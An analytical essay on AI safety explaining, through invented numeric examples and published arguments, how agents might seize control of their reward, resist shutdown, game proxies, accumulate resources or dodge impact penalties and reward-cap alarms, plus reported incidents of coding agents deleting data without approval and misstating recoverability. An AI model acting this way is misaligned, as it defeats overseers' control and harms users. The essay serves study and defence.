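The most serious mismatch occurs when an agent is pessimistic about the world but its reward is fixed. In an invented example, an agent writes reports and its supervisors score them. The agent's designers define its reward as the score that reaches its memory. The agent can do the work under supervision or take control of the program that records the scores. Taking control earns nothing at first and full marks afterwards, for an average of 0.8.

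| World | Probability | Supervised work | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors keep the project going | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Supervisors end the project early | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected value | | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected value does the supervised work. An agent that plans for the worst case takes control, because its uncertainty comes from the supervisors and taking control removes their influence on the outcome. Even mild pessimism can cause this. If the agent deducts λ times the gap between an option's expected and lowest values, supervised work is worth 0.84 − 0.54λ and taking control is still worth 0.8, so the agent takes control once λ exceeds about 0.074.

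The example assumes that taking control can't fail. If the agent also considered a world where the supervisors catch it and its score is zero, pessimism would favour doing the work. But this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because it can rule out more of the ways it might get caught.

Doubt about the reward gives better protection, as it did for the agent that might seize its operators' keyboard. Suppose the agent adds a model in which reward depends on whether the supervisors are really satisfied, so supervised work scores 0.9 and taking control scores 0. The worst cases are now 0.3 for the work and 0 for taking control, so the agent does the work.

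But the agent has to take the new model seriously. Suppose the three models have probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2%, in the order introduced, and the agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, keeps models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β.

| β | Models kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.88 | Project continues | Supervised work |
| From 0.88 to just below 0.98 | Project continues, project ends early | Taking control |
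| 0.98 or more | All three | Supervised work |

Raising β from 0.8 to 0.95 makes this agent dangerous, and raising it further to 0.99 makes it safe again. A developer who tested only the lowest and highest settings would miss the problem.

The added model plays the same role as the twin in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. The twin predicts zero reward after an unprecedented event. The theorem covers taking control of the reward if that has never happened before and the agent's models can recognize it.

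### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

The report-writing agent takes control because it is pessimistic. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would probably take control without being pessimistic, even if it began unsure what its reward depended on.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two models explain everything the agent has seen, one in which reward is the number on the box and one in which it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward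 matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the first model and tries to control what the camera sees.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
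3. It isn't strongly biased towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it earns 0.84 per step from supervised work, and running a test means giving up one step's reward but might reveal a way to earn 1 per step. With 1,000 steps left, a successful test would add about 160 in later reward, so the test is worthwhile if its chance of success is above roughly 0.5%. With five steps left, a successful test would add only 0.64, so the test is never worthwhile. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider short-sighted agents as a possible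 remedy.

A quick cheat wouldn't be enough for a far-sighted agent, because people would notice and shut it down, so it would have to make sure they couldn't. It would always have some use for more resources and better defences, because raising its chance of receiving full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% still increases its expected reward.

The argument does not apply to Cohen's pessimistic agent, which violates the second assumption because its pessimism keeps it from running the test. The report-writing agent has nothing to test, since its designers have told it that the equivalent of the camera hypothesis is true.

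### Objections to the argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the idea that trained agents want reward at all. In its main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever thoughts led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible.

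Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done without pursuing reward. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use its early scores to work out what counts as success. Cohen also considers evolution a slow optimizer that can't prepare people for situations that haven't happened yet, such as the invention of sperm banks, but a learning algorithm with a world model can train an agent on imagined situations.

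The video-game reply shows that a capable agent will need to model its reward, but not that it will prefer the reward to what the reward measures. Someone can use the score to learn a game and still not want to edit it. But Turner's objection doesn't remove every motive for taking control. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who suggests that the robot might seize the button to stop people from changing its values.

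Turner's objection also covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, according to a later note on the post. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training would produce a similar agent. The agent in the invented example is closer to AIXI because it searches for plans with a high predicted reward. So the dispute is mostly about which kind of agent developers will build.

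The third assumption fails for some agents. A chess program has only seen chessboards, so "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers and memory cells. Cohen accepts this but expects that agents doing useful work in the real world will have to model computers anyway, so the second theory would add little complexity. The argument also doesn't apply to agents too weak to resist being switched off, and Cohen doesn't claim that merely human-level AI would be an existential danger.

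Cohen's estimates are personal judgements. One is that if developers build dangerously advanced, long-term agents without trying to break any of the assumptions, there is at most a 10% chance that every agent would happen to break at least one assumption.

### Penalties and alarms that can backfire

Cohen's essay argues that impact penalties can encourage an agent to take control, which they are meant to discourage. Keeping the starting state within reach is a goal like any other, and power helps the agent achieve it. This argument applies better to a penalty for losing access to the starting state than to relative reachability, which gives no credit for reaching more states than the baseline would. Even under relative reachability, an agent whose task cuts off some states could seek just enough power to get them back.

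AUP makes this route less attractive by penalizing gains in the agent's own power. Cohen objects that the agent could build a helper that takes over and keeps the original agent's abilities steady. The penalty would then be low even though the world had changed completely. The success of this workaround depends on whether building the helper changes the agent's measured ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

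Developers may be able to detect a plan to take control. Cohen suggests never giving a reward above 0.9. If the agent's world model then predicts rewards of 1, it predicts that the rewards will stop coming from people. This check would catch the report-writing agent, which expects a reward of 1 once it has control. But the check works best if developers only use it to decide when to shut the agent down. If they train the agent to avoid failing the check, it may learn to give itself exactly 0.9.

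### When annotators share a mistaken view

Suppose someone asks how often employees should change their passwords. Many annotators favor monthly changes, although current security guidance advises against routine changes. In this invented example, five reward models all score the advice to change passwords monthly at about 6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their scores for the correct advice average 6.5, but with a standard deviation of 1, because some annotators found it persuasive and others distrusted it.

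An agent that chooses by average score gives the correct advice. An agent that uses a lower confidence bound with λ = 1 scores the familiar but bad advice at 5.8 and the correct advice at 5.5, so it gives the bad advice. It does this whenever λ is above 0.625. The correct advice gets the larger penalty because people disagree about correct but unfamiliar answers, while a mistake they share produces consistent labels.

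An evaluator can look for this problem by having security specialists check the answers on which the reward models agree most. Developers may otherwise see little reason to check those answers.

### When a harmless-looking act has unforeseen effects

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared files and isn't sure whether staff want folders sorted by date, client or project. It expects renaming one folder to be worth at least 1 point under every utility function it considers, so the change passes a worst-case rule. But the payroll program finds the folder by its old name, so nobody gets paid that week, which is worth −50 under every one of those functions.

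Adding a thousand more utility functions wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have used them all to judge the same wrong prediction. It needed to be less certain of the prediction. If it had given a 5% chance to another program depending on the name, renaming the folder would have been worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 on average. Even an agent with no pessimism would then have left the folder alone or searched for programs that used it.

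We can tell from the complaints which uncertainty mattered. If the agent had misjudged people's preferences, some staff would probably have liked the new name. But everyone objects, including those who wanted the folders reorganized.

### When a careful agent pursues a bad proxy

An agent that doubts its own competence has good reason to check its work, get more time and ask for better tools. These steps make it more likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a proxy has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize, and carrying out a plan more carefully does not help the proxy meet them.

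Suppose a support agent earns 100 points for closing a batch of customer requests, whether or not it has solved the customers' problems. It has a 10% chance of failing to close them, and it loses 0.1 points for each check it runs. If a check catches 80% of the remaining failures, the first three checks are worth running and the fourth isn't. If the agent pessimistically assumes that a check catches only half of them, it runs six. All six test only whether the requests are closed, so the agent still doesn't find out whether the customers' problems are solved.

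The same agent might request administrator access so that a missing permission can't stop it, or reserve extra computing time in case it has to start again. It may ask a person how to close a difficult request, but it won't ask whether closing it is right. The clearest warning is that customers write in again with the same problem. Developers can limit the damage by capping the agent's resources, and can fix the cause by scoring a sample of requests on what the customers say a week later.

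### Damage caused by deployed agents

Several people and companies reported damage by AI agents in 2025 and early 2026. We can tell from their accounts which uncertainty mattered in some of these cases, but not all.

The clearest case is from July 2025, when product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it moved then overwrote the previous one. The agent's world model was wrong about the state of the disk, and listing the folder's contents would have revealed the error.

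In the same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission, so the problem wasn't doubt about his preferences. The agent also wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin then restored it, so the agent was mistaken about the world. It is unclear why the agent deleted the database. It may have wrongly believed that the database was already empty, or it may have failed to apply his instruction. It wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

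Late in 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reported that an agent had wiped an entire drive when it was supposed to clear one project's cache. The agent said its command had targeted the top level of the drive instead of the project's folder. If so, it did something other than what it meant to do, which suggests a failure of competence. But if it wrote the command it intended and misjudged how the computer would interpret it, the error was in its world model.

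A case from February 2026 better illustrates uncertainty about competence. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. It began deleting emails without approval. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction in the process. The agent had worked well on a smaller test inbox, so a lower bound on its competence based on those trials would have been too optimistic.

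The evidence is least conclusive for an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a software environment, which interrupted a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error and said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The agent's world model may have failed to predict the outage, or the agent may have predicted it but had an objective that gave the outage no weight. Telling which happened would require a record of what the agent predicted before it acted.

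None of the damage in these five cases seems to have come from doubt about what people wanted, so a worst-case rule over preferences probably would not have prevented it. However, the cases aren't a representative sample. People notice a missing database at once, but errors in a reward model can go unnoticed for as long as users like the results, so public reports will tend to understate those errors.
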